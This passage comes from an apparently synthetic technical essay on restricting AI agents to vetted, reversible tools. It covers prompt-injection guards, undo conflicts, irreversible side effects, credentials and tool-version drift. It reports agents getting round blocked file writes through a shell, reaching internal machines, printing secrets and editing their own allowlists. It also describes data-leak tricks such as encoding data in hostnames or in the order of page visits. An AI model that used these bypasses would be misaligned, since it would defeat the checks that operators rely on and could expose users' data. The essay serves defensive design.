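They tested the guard on recordings of 2,158 benchmark runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,046 from AgentDojo and 1,112 from τ²-bench. Of these runs, 949 contained instructions planted by attackers, and the other 1,209 were ordinary. They assigned reversibility classes to the benchmarks' 106 functions, then worked out which recorded calls each rule would have held for a person's approval. They left the list of approved destinations empty.

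The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the result to a particular action:

| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard that treats web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

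All 11 extra cases come from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the guard held 14 harmful actions and the read/write rule held three. They all depend on treating web retrieval as a possible leak. The read/write rule never holds reads, so it misses any leak that occurs through one.

Preventing 29 out of 29 attacks doesn't establish a 100% prevention rate. The researchers excluded 18 successful attacks because they couldn't tell which action had done the harm, and the guard might do worse on those. Even if the 29 were a random sample, a guard that missed one attack in ten would still catch all 29 about 5% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. The runs also come from one model, which is old by current standards.

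More importantly, nobody reran the agents with the guard switched on. Holding a call prevents harm only if the person refuses it, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment often failed to do so. A live agent might also have tried another way to get the same result after a refusal.

The guard made only nine more approval requests than the read/write rule in ordinary runs, an increase of about 0.5%. But the change varied widely between tasks. Requests rose from 34 to 47 in the 21 ordinary Slack runs and fell from 28 to 24 in the workspace tasks. An agent that often uses the web would probably interrupt people much more.

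### What approved destinations give up

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can list every safe web address, which undermines the obvious fix of letting the agent contact only approved destinations. They also describe a coding agent whose allowlist let it run a simple network-testing command without approval but didn't restrict where the command could connect. An attacker used the command to leak secrets, because the name of the site being tested can carry data.

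OpenAI also says a list of trusted sites is not enough because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a very strict list produces so many warnings that people start clicking through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. An agent can open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

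A web address that contains a customer's street is very unlikely to be in that index. But the private tracking page for a customer's parcel isn't in it either, so the shop's agent couldn't open that page without help. An attacker could also, in principle, get around the check by publishing a page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent open them in an order that spells out a secret.

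More simply, the shop's developers can replace `fetch_page` with `track_parcel`, which takes only an order number. Ordinary code then builds the web address from the courier and tracking number in the order record, so the model can't add anything to it. But the agent can't follow a link that a customer sends, and a developer has to write new code whenever the shop changes courier.

When an agent needs to write freely to outsiders, developers can use information-flow control, which labels sensitive data and applies the same label to whatever the agent derives from it. FlowSeal, the gate described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses this method to track what an agent has read. It allows calls to trusted destinations, blocks calls to untrusted ones, and can ask the data's owner for consent.

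The drawback is label creep, where one sensitive read early in a session can restrict every later call. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose label can only rise. If an agent with a low label reads something with a high one, its label becomes high, and so does the label of everything it does afterwards.

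Gregory and colleagues simulated teams of agents working through tasks of up to 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced this share. Adding more agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No design stopped the labels from spreading. The simulation involved no language models, so its results don't show how many real tasks would fail.

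*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that strict labels work poorly for tasks that require some disclosure. A useful reply to a shop customer nearly always contains details of that customer's order, so the gate would have to determine which details this person may see.

### When somebody else has edited the data

An undo can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit to a text file followed, in some cases, by a colleague's edit, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used:

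| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In a separate paragraph | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work erased | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work erased | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

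A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to try to remove only the agent's changes. If later edits overlap with those changes, the merge can't separate them safely, so a person has to decide what to keep.

Restoring the whole file worked as an undo should, returning the file to its state before the agent touched it. The same thing happened in a SQLite database. The agent created a table, another user added a row, and dropping the table returned the database to its starting state but deleted the row. Restoring the starting state is therefore the wrong goal once other people have made changes.

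The Git undo that Waghmare and Sufi tested removes the latest commit, whoever made it. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk.

Narrow undos did better. When the agent had updated one database row and somebody later changed a different row, restoring the first row's saved value preserved the later change. In all these tests, one edit finished before the next began, so they don't cover a colleague saving a file while the undo runs.

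Whole-file restoration is also used outside the laboratory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose undo command finds the files that have changed since a snapshot and restores them from it. If a colleague had also edited one of those files after the snapshot, that edit would presumably be lost too.

Agents are better at protecting other people's edits while they work. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same OpenAI model. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool refused to overwrite a file that had changed since the agent read it. But the agents kept the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, because the model either read the file again or only added to the end. An undo script usually runs without a model, so it has to check for changes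 itself.

The fix is to check the version before every undo, as the shop's `change_address` does. Some undos will then stop and wait for a person instead of going through automatically. A stopped undo can also block undos of earlier changes. If the agent changed an address twice and a support worker then corrected it, neither of the agent's changes can be undone automatically. Staff can still undo the agent's changes to other orders.

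A lock avoids the conflict. In *Cassette-Editor* (2026), a system in which people and agents edit the same media project, only the running agent can save changes. It must reread the current version if its proposed edit is out of date. The drawback is that people can't edit or undo anything until the agent finishes or pauses.

### Consequences that survive an undo

Even if nobody else touches the data, other people may act on what they have seen. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, catalogue eight ways in which an agent's task can leave the outside world in the wrong state:

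| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | After a lost confirmation, the agent pays an invoice again |
| Missing effect | The task counts as complete, but the payment never went through |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it paid |
| Uncompensated residue | The trip is off, but the non-refundable ticket remains |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, which is then denied |
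| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose reservation another branch of the task later cancels |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same document |
| Phantom compensation | An offer is withdrawn, but the supplier has already acted on it |

Phantom compensation is the hardest to repair. It unfolds in four steps:

1. The agent sends an offer to a supplier.
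2. The supplier acts on it, for example by turning away another customer.
3. The agent withdraws the offer, and the withdrawal succeeds.
4. The other customer has gone elsewhere, and the supplier has lost the sale.

The supplier's decision was not one of the agent's calls, so the agent's log shows only an offer and a successful withdrawal. Everything appears settled, and the log contains nothing to undo.

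A list of reversible tools would exclude sending offers, but the same problem can arise with a tool that seems safe. Suppose the shop lets its agent change prices and saves each old price. The agent mistakenly cuts a £200 coat to £20, and 50 customers order it before staff restore the price an hour later. The shop still has to honour those orders or disappoint the customers, even though the price change has been reversed.

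The shop's six existing tools can also add up to an irreversible result. The agent might put a refund on hold and draft an email telling the customer about it. A support worker sends the email, and a colleague then cancels the hold because the claim was mistaken. Every call and every undo worked, but the customer is expecting money that won't arrive. The executor could record that the draft depends on the hold and warn the colleague before the cancellation. That would help with the shop's own records, but it couldn't undo what the customer has already read.

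Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only reliable remedy for an outsider's reaction is to control, before it happens, who can see a change that isn't final. The shop could have the agent propose prices and let staff publish them. None of the six agent systems they reviewed, including Atomix, Cordon and RAC, controls outsiders' reactions, and MCP's standard hints can't express who will see a change.

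Hiding changes until a person approves them slows the agent and rules out some jobs. For example, an agent that negotiates for a buyer can't learn how the seller will respond without making an offer.

The catalogue describes eight anomalies but doesn't measure how often they occur. It also leaves out security attacks and mislabeled tools, so a system free of all eight could still leak data or delete the wrong thing.

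### Tools and credentials that bypass the list

Suppose an engineer adds a command shell to the shop's six tools so that the agent can produce sales reports. The reversibility ratio falls only from 1 to 6/7, or about 0.86, but reversibility is no longer guaranteed, because a shell runs any command the model writes. The agent can now do whatever its account and network connection allow, including actions the developers excluded from the tool list.

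In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even with approval prompts switched off. But the agent wrote a file there through its shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Nobody had told the model to evade a restriction; the shell was another way to finish its task.

The same gap appeared for web access. The page-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine they are contacting, but a shell command skips that check. Codex CLI's agent reached an internal machine in all five runs, Gemini CLI's agent did so in one, and Claude Code's agent never tried. Five runs per agent are too few to estimate how often this happens, but even a single success shows that a check inside one tool doesn't restrict another.

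An agent with a shell may also be able to change the allowlist. All three coding agents could edit their own settings files when approval prompts were off, although the researchers didn't test whether the new settings took effect. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which a different coding agent added commands to its own allowlist. The allowlist therefore has to be stored where the agent's account can't modify it.

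Removing general-purpose tools closes this gap but makes agents less capable. The agents that Eisenach and colleagues tested solved far fewer command-line tasks without a shell. Developers who need a shell can run it in a sandbox like Cordon's. The sandbox then provides the protection, and the developers have to decide which changes to copy back to the real system.

A stray credential can do as much damage as a shell, and the PocketOS agent needed both to delete the database. Li and colleagues also found that a program running under any of the three agents could read secrets held by the same user's other programs. When they asked the agents to read one of these secrets, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four. Gemini CLI masked it each time, but this was the model's behavior and no restriction enforced it.

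Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is safer. The executor can hold them and add one to a request after checking the call. Li and colleagues did something similar in their experiment, where a relay outside the agent's container held the key to the model. Each credential should also carry only the permissions its job requires, to limit what someone could do with a leaked one.

Agents that delegate work need a further limit. In Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder whenever its parent could. Tallam proposes that authority should shrink with each delegation. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the permissions held by each person or agent in the chain, the last agent can use only

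*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

the permissions that all of them share. A sub-agent could then never do something that the person who started the task was not allowed to do.

These measures require a separate account or a narrow credential for each job, and somebody has to keep those accounts and credentials up to date. The measures also stop the agent from getting around an obstacle on its own. If a credential expires in the middle of a task, the agent has to stop and wait for a person, even if another file contains a working credential.

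## What the restriction costs in flexibility, coverage and upkeep

A person has to take over whenever an agent stops and waits, which happens for every email and refund with the online shop's list. If the agent drafts 300 emails a day and a worker takes 30 seconds to read and send each one, the emails alone take two and a half hours. The agent also can't do anything its six tools don't cover, and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

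### How often a task needs an irreversible step

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. By that estimate, limiting agents to a list of reversible tools would rarely block an action.

The replay of recorded benchmark runs by Waghmare and Sufi points the other way. In 770 of the ordinary runs, the agent had completed its task. The table shows how many of those 770 runs would have finished without an approval request, and what share of calls each rule would have held across all 1,209 ordinary runs:

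| Rule | Successful runs with no approval request | Share of all calls held |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 312 (41%) | 12.4% |
| Ask about every write | 118 (15%) | 21.6% |
| Session guard | 119 (15%) | 21.7% |

The session guard is the closest of these to a list of reversible tools, because it requires confirmation for every call rated compensable or worse. It interrupted almost as many runs as the rule about writes, apparently because Waghmare and Sufi rated nearly all the changes in these benchmarks compensable or worse.

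Several differences between the two studies help explain the gap:

- **Tasks.** Nearly half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. The replay used customer service and office tasks, such as changing orders and flights.
- **Thresholds.** Anthropic counted only actions that seemed irreversible. The rule about writes stops every change, including those that staff could easily undo.
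- **Units.** Anthropic counted single calls, while the replay counted whole runs. One held call is enough to interrupt a run.

A small share of calls can affect a large share of tasks. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and each call were independent of the others, a task with 50 calls would contain at least one irreversible call with probability

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The runs in the replay were much shorter, averaging about seven calls. At that length the same formula gives only about 6%, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and the thresholds.

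Real calls are not independent, because irreversible ones cluster in certain agents. A coding agent may never send an email, while an agent that answers customers may send one in every task. Suppose one agent in ten makes all the irreversible calls, at a rate of 8%. The average is still 0.8%, but the share of 50-call tasks with an irreversible call falls to

0.1 × (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) ≈ 0.10.

The 33% figure is therefore probably too high as an average over all agents, but it is far too low for the one agent in ten that makes an irreversible call in 98% of its tasks.

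The share of tasks with an irreversible call could be slightly higher if the calls were distributed differently. At a rate of 0.8%, a 50-call task contains 0.4 irreversible calls on average. If no task had more than one, for example because agents' only irreversible call is to send a finished report at the end, 40% of tasks would contain one, the highest share possible at this rate.

Bharti (2026) found in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that about 1.5% of the entries in the official MCP registry changed on a typical day. If those changes had fallen on entries at random, 35.8% of entries would have changed within 30 days. Only 11.9% did, because the same entries kept changing.

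The 0.8% figure has other limits as a guide to what agents would lose under a list. Anthropic drew its sample call by call, so long coding jobs with many file edits count for more than short jobs with one important action. Claude classified each call without seeing the whole task and could not always tell a real action from a test. Anthropic also estimates that 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, so some developers may already have removed the irreversible tools a list would exclude.

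An interrupted run can still succeed if a person approves the call or, when the agent is restricted to a list of allowed tools, takes the step themselves. The loss is greater when nobody is available to do this. When POLAR refused outright any call it found no way to undo, one model's score on retail tasks fell by more than half.

### What fixed tools cannot express

If a customer asks the shop to send two orders in one parcel, an agent with `run_sql` could probably link them in the database. The shop's agent can only add a note for the warehouse, even though staff could easily unlink the orders later. The list excludes many harmless actions like this because nobody has built a tool for them.

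Developers can recover some flexibility by letting the agent write code that calls the permitted tools. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary tool use, in which the model makes a call, reads the result and decides what to do next. With code execution, the model writes a program that makes all the calls it needs, a sandbox runs it, and the model reads the result. To add a note to 200 delayed orders, the agent could write one short loop instead of making 200 separate calls.

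Letting an agent run programs in a sandbox doesn't weaken the list of permitted tools if the sandbox has no network connection, no credentials and no way to affect anything except through those tools. The executor still checks every call, and staff can undo the calls in reverse order. But a loop can repeat a mistake 200 times in a few seconds, so the executor should limit how many changes one program can make.

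Code also lets developers inspect what an agent plans to do before it acts. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program for the whole task. Ordinary security software can then trace where data goes and check whether the plan fits the user's goal. This works only if each tool has a clear meaning, as `hold_refund` does and a shell command may not.

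Models are generally good at writing code in place of ordinary tool calls. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites a comparison of 14 models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which 11 did at least as well with code. It also cites a test in which a coding agent had only a tool for running code. Costs fell, and the agent passed about as many tasks as before.

However, an agent's success can depend on how its tools are described. *Beyond Plain MCP* reports that just adding the form of each function's result to its description changed some agents' success rates by up to 40 percentage points, but had no such effect on others. A developer who tries code execution with poorly described tools could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

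A program built from permitted tools can still do only what those tools allow, whereas a shell can do more. The evidence on how much a shell adds is mixed. Eisenach and colleagues' agents solved far fewer command-line tasks with restricted tools than with a shell, even when they could write small programs as extra tools. Much of the gap therefore probably came from actions that the restricted tools could not perform. But Lyu and colleagues' agent did better with narrow tools built for its tasks.

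*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares MCP tools with the command line on one software task, using five models and seven scaffoldings, the programs that run an agent's loop. Two of the scaffoldings could not use MCP, and they completed every run with command-line tools. The other five cost 5 to 28 times as much even with no MCP tools attached, so the tools did not cause the difference.

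When a scaffolding supported both MCP tools and the command line, the agent failed about equally often with each. Costs varied too much from run to run to tell which was cheaper. The result shows that an agent can do this kind of work without MCP tools, but one task is not enough to establish how much an agent would lose by being limited to a fixed set of tools.

In the same study, the agent used the attached MCP tools exclusively in only six of 21 runs. This gives developers a good reason not to offer safe tools alongside a shell and rely on the agent to choose them.

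Shells also let agents find routes that nobody planned. *MCPWorld* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents with and without a shell, checks whether an agent completes certain key steps in a task. Agents with a shell sometimes skipped these steps and still completed the task. Developers who want agents to solve unfamiliar problems will welcome such shortcuts, but they can't test in advance whether an unforeseen route can be undone.

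### Agents that operate a screen or browser

Some agents use software through its screen, as people do, with a few very general tools such as clicking at a position, typing text and scrolling. The same `click` can save a draft or delete an account, depending on what is under the pointer. An agent that is allowed to use `click` can therefore do almost anything the user can do on that screen, but without it the agent can do very little. Constraining the arguments doesn't help, because a schema can specify only that a position consists of two numbers.

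Christodorescu and colleagues think it makes no sense to write security rules about clicks and keystrokes. They describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that checks the web requests the browser sends. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request before a site can delete an account, and software can recognise that request more reliably than it can interpret a click. But ceLLMate needs each site's developers to specify what the site's requests mean.

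The right permissions also change from task to task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent doesn't need to write anything. A fixed list has to cover both requests, so it allows more than the summary requires. Permissions written for each request, like ToolFence's, better suit an agent with such varied work.

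Developers can also add fixed tools to an agent that operates a screen. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that this made most models more accurate and reduced the number of steps they took. The agents could still click, so the extra tools didn't restrict them. To restrict an agent, developers would have to build enough tools to remove clicking altogether, or give the agent an account that can't take irreversible actions.

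### Whether a shorter list helps the model choose

Supporters of a short tool list can argue that it partly offsets its own drawbacks, because a model with fewer tools has fewer chances to pick the wrong one. OpenAI's advice to keep the list short is based on this idea.

Uppala tested it as part of the follow-up experiment that allowed models to decline. The table shows how many of 140 ordinary requests each model completed when it saw every tool with no guidance, and when the proxy showed it only the permitted ones:

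| Model | All tools shown | Only permitted tools shown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 18.6% |

Llama did better with the shorter list and Qwen did worse. Haiku improved by three requests, which could easily be chance. Two of the three models are small open ones, and the shorter lists probably still contained dozens of tools, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do with six tools.

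A larger experiment suggests that removing tools is mostly harmless if the agent doesn't need them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 201 tasks that used tools from 123 MCP servers. A language model then modified the servers to imitate real updates, and the models repeated the tasks. Adding or modifying tools hurt performance badly, but removing redundant tools or arguments made almost no difference. This is evidence against long tool lists that keep growing, but it doesn't show that shortening a list makes a model much better.

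Extra tools may occasionally help. *OSWorld-MCP* reports that adding tools could raise accuracy even on tasks where none of them was useful, and attributes this to the tools helping the model rule out irrelevant approaches.

The shop can therefore expect its short list to prevent some wrong choices, but it shouldn't count on a large gain.

### How often published tools change

Somebody has to check each tool again when it changes. How often that happens depends heavily on where the tools come from.

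Liu and colleagues collected the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The researchers also monitored servers that ran on other people's machines, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. A developer who relies on hosted tools can therefore lose them without warning.

A review can go out of date quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that among servers whose public listing changed, half first changed on the day they were published. It also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host but kept the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an agent using one of them would have started sending its data to a machine nobody had vetted.

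Other servers' registry listings hardly change. Of the listings that Bharti observed often enough to judge, three-quarters stayed the same for 89 days, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. These figures don't cover changes to tool definitions, which are not part of the listing.

To test reviewing only the servers that change most often, Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had changed their description before. It also missed all the new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash (a short code computed from the text) changes, and also checking the whole registry regularly.

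### Deciding which changes need a review

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, counted how many reviews different rules would require. They ran 604 releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and compared the tool definitions in successive releases. The table covers tools that existed both before and after an update:

| When a person has to approve the tool again | Approvals needed |
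|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new schema might allow something the old one didn't | 645 |
| The new schema might reject a call the old one accepted | 617 |

The strictest rule would require about 95 approvals a month. Almost all of them would be for popular third-party servers, which needed about eight approvals per update. The protocol's official servers needed about one approval for every three updates.

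The last two rules need similar numbers of approvals but catch different changes. Write [*S*] for all the calls that the old schema accepts and [*S*′] for all the calls that the new one accepts. A programmer who wants old calls to keep working needs

[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′],

which means that the new schema accepts everything the old one did. A developer who wants an update to give the agent no new powers needs roughly the reverse,

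[*S*′] ⊆ [*S*].

SchemaCaps checks each argument separately for new powers and accounts for default values. The rule that only protects old calls would have silently accepted 412 changes that let the agent do something new.

One of these changes was to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. It let the agent choose which shell would interpret a command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one shell might not hold in another. An update to another server, Firecrawl, added an argument for a web address that tells a service where to send data. A tool that gains such an argument may no longer be reversible. Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with this kind of power, most of them in six servers.

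Developers can't expect their software to detect when an approved tool's schema widens. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including programs that run agents and a security scanner, and could determine how six of them behaved. None of the six required new approval when a tool's schema widened. The editor VS Code, for example, ties a user's approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after the update.

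An allowlist does save work on new tools, because nobody has to review one until somebody wants the agent to use it. The 39 servers added 907 tools over the period, and the executor would block all of them by default.

### Why pinning a version is not enough

Developers can avoid many of these reviews by pinning a tool, which means continuing to use the exact version they tested. Administrators face the same choice with application allowlisting, where a computer runs only approved programs. They can identify a program by the hash of its file and approve it again after every update, or they can trust anything with the publisher's signature, which lets updates install smoothly but unchecked. Browsers take a middle course, according to Ameur and colleagues, by disabling an extension when an update adds a permission.

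Pinning a tool to one version also keeps that version's faults. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a server for accessing databases. Version 0.22.2 could change data even in its read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five tests. A developer who had pinned the earlier version as a read-only tool would have kept the fault.

Returning to an old version can be dangerous too. If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. If a developer goes back from version 1.4 to 1.3 because of trouble with another tool, the agent's next call could publish the company's code. In the tests, a call that explicitly set the repository to private worked the same way in both versions, so the executor should fill in such arguments instead of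 relying on defaults.

A tool can also change while its version stays the same, because its server may just forward requests to a service someone else runs. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to behave differently, although every server still reported its original version. The experiment also flagged a tool that lists the folders an agent may access, but only because the researchers' own computer had changed.

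The developers therefore have to repeat their tests on a schedule as well as after updates. They need a test account for an outside service, since they can't test undoing changes on real customers' data.

### The work of maintaining the list

For a list like the shop's, the recurring work includes:

- **Vetting new tools.** Somebody reads the code, rates its worst effect and writes an undo. The new tool also has to be safe alongside the existing ones, since `fetch_page` was harmless until the same agent could read customers' orders.
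- **Testing the undo again.** A program can run most of these tests overnight. A person has to look into the failures and add new cases, such as the unfinished merge that broke the undo in Git.
- **Updating pinned versions.** Developers still need security fixes, so they have to move to a new version eventually and repeat the tests.
- **Reviewing changed definitions.** The shop wrote all six of its tools, so it can review changes before releasing them. A company that uses outside servers has to respond to other people's changes.
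- **Handling requests for missing tools.** Staff need a way to ask for a tool, and the developers need time to build it. If this takes weeks, somebody will be tempted to give the agent a shell in the meantime.

The log of refused and declined requests can help maintainers decide which tools to add. If the shop's agent hands over 40 requests a week to combine parcels, a tool for that is probably worth building, but a person can handle one such request a month.

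Mohammadi and colleagues counted the lines of code needed to describe tools to their runtime, Atomix. Each tool's adapter took about 17 lines, or roughly 340 for the 20 tools in their prototype. Try-confirm-cancel needed about 50 lines per tool, and a method that combines locks with a log needed about 30. At 17 lines per tool, the shop could describe its six tools in about 100 lines.

This suggests that writing the descriptions takes little work, but it doesn't include the time people spend finding out what a tool really does, which is when the dangerous mistakes happen. Mohammadi and colleagues leave automatic checks for such mistakes to future work.

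AI may reduce the work of building tools more than the work of approving them. Like the tool-building agent in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an agent could write a tool for combining parcels when the shop needs one, and generate hundreds of tests for it. But if the agent can also add its own tools to the list without review, the list may include tools that no person has checked. The developers would have to read each new tool or rely on proofs like L3M's.

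Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 approvals in 21 months could lead people to approve changes without reading them. Reviewers of tool updates can take a day to decide while the old version keeps running, which gives them an advantage over people who approve an agent's calls, but they still need enough time to review each update.

### Which tasks suit the restriction

The restriction has few drawbacks when an agent does the same kind of work every day on records that its owners control, such as sorting support tickets, correcting product descriptions or preparing invoices for a clerk to send. Developers can foresee most of the actions, the database can keep old values, and outsiders see the result only after a person releases it. If staff already read every invoice before sending it, the restriction adds almost no work for them.

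It is less clear how well the restriction suits coding. Version control makes most file edits easy to undo, which may be one reason Anthropic found so few irreversible actions. But coding agents often need a shell to build and test programs, and a fixed set of tools can't cover every project's needs. A developer can let the agent work freely in a sandbox with no outside access and limit it to a short list of vetted tools for any action that reaches outside the sandbox, such as publishing a release.

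The restriction causes the most problems when an agent's whole job is to act on the outside world. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to send offers, and one that trades shares has to place orders that other people accept within seconds. If a person has to approve every offer or trade, the agent is little more than an adviser. A personal assistant that books tickets on any website also needs more tools than anyone can build and maintain, because there are too many sites.

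A clerk can carefully review 20 refunds a day, but not 20,000, so a large retailer might let its agent pay refunds below £10 without review and accept that it will never recover some of the money. That would be a reasonable business decision, but `issue_refund` would then be on the list because the losses are small, not because refunds are reversible.
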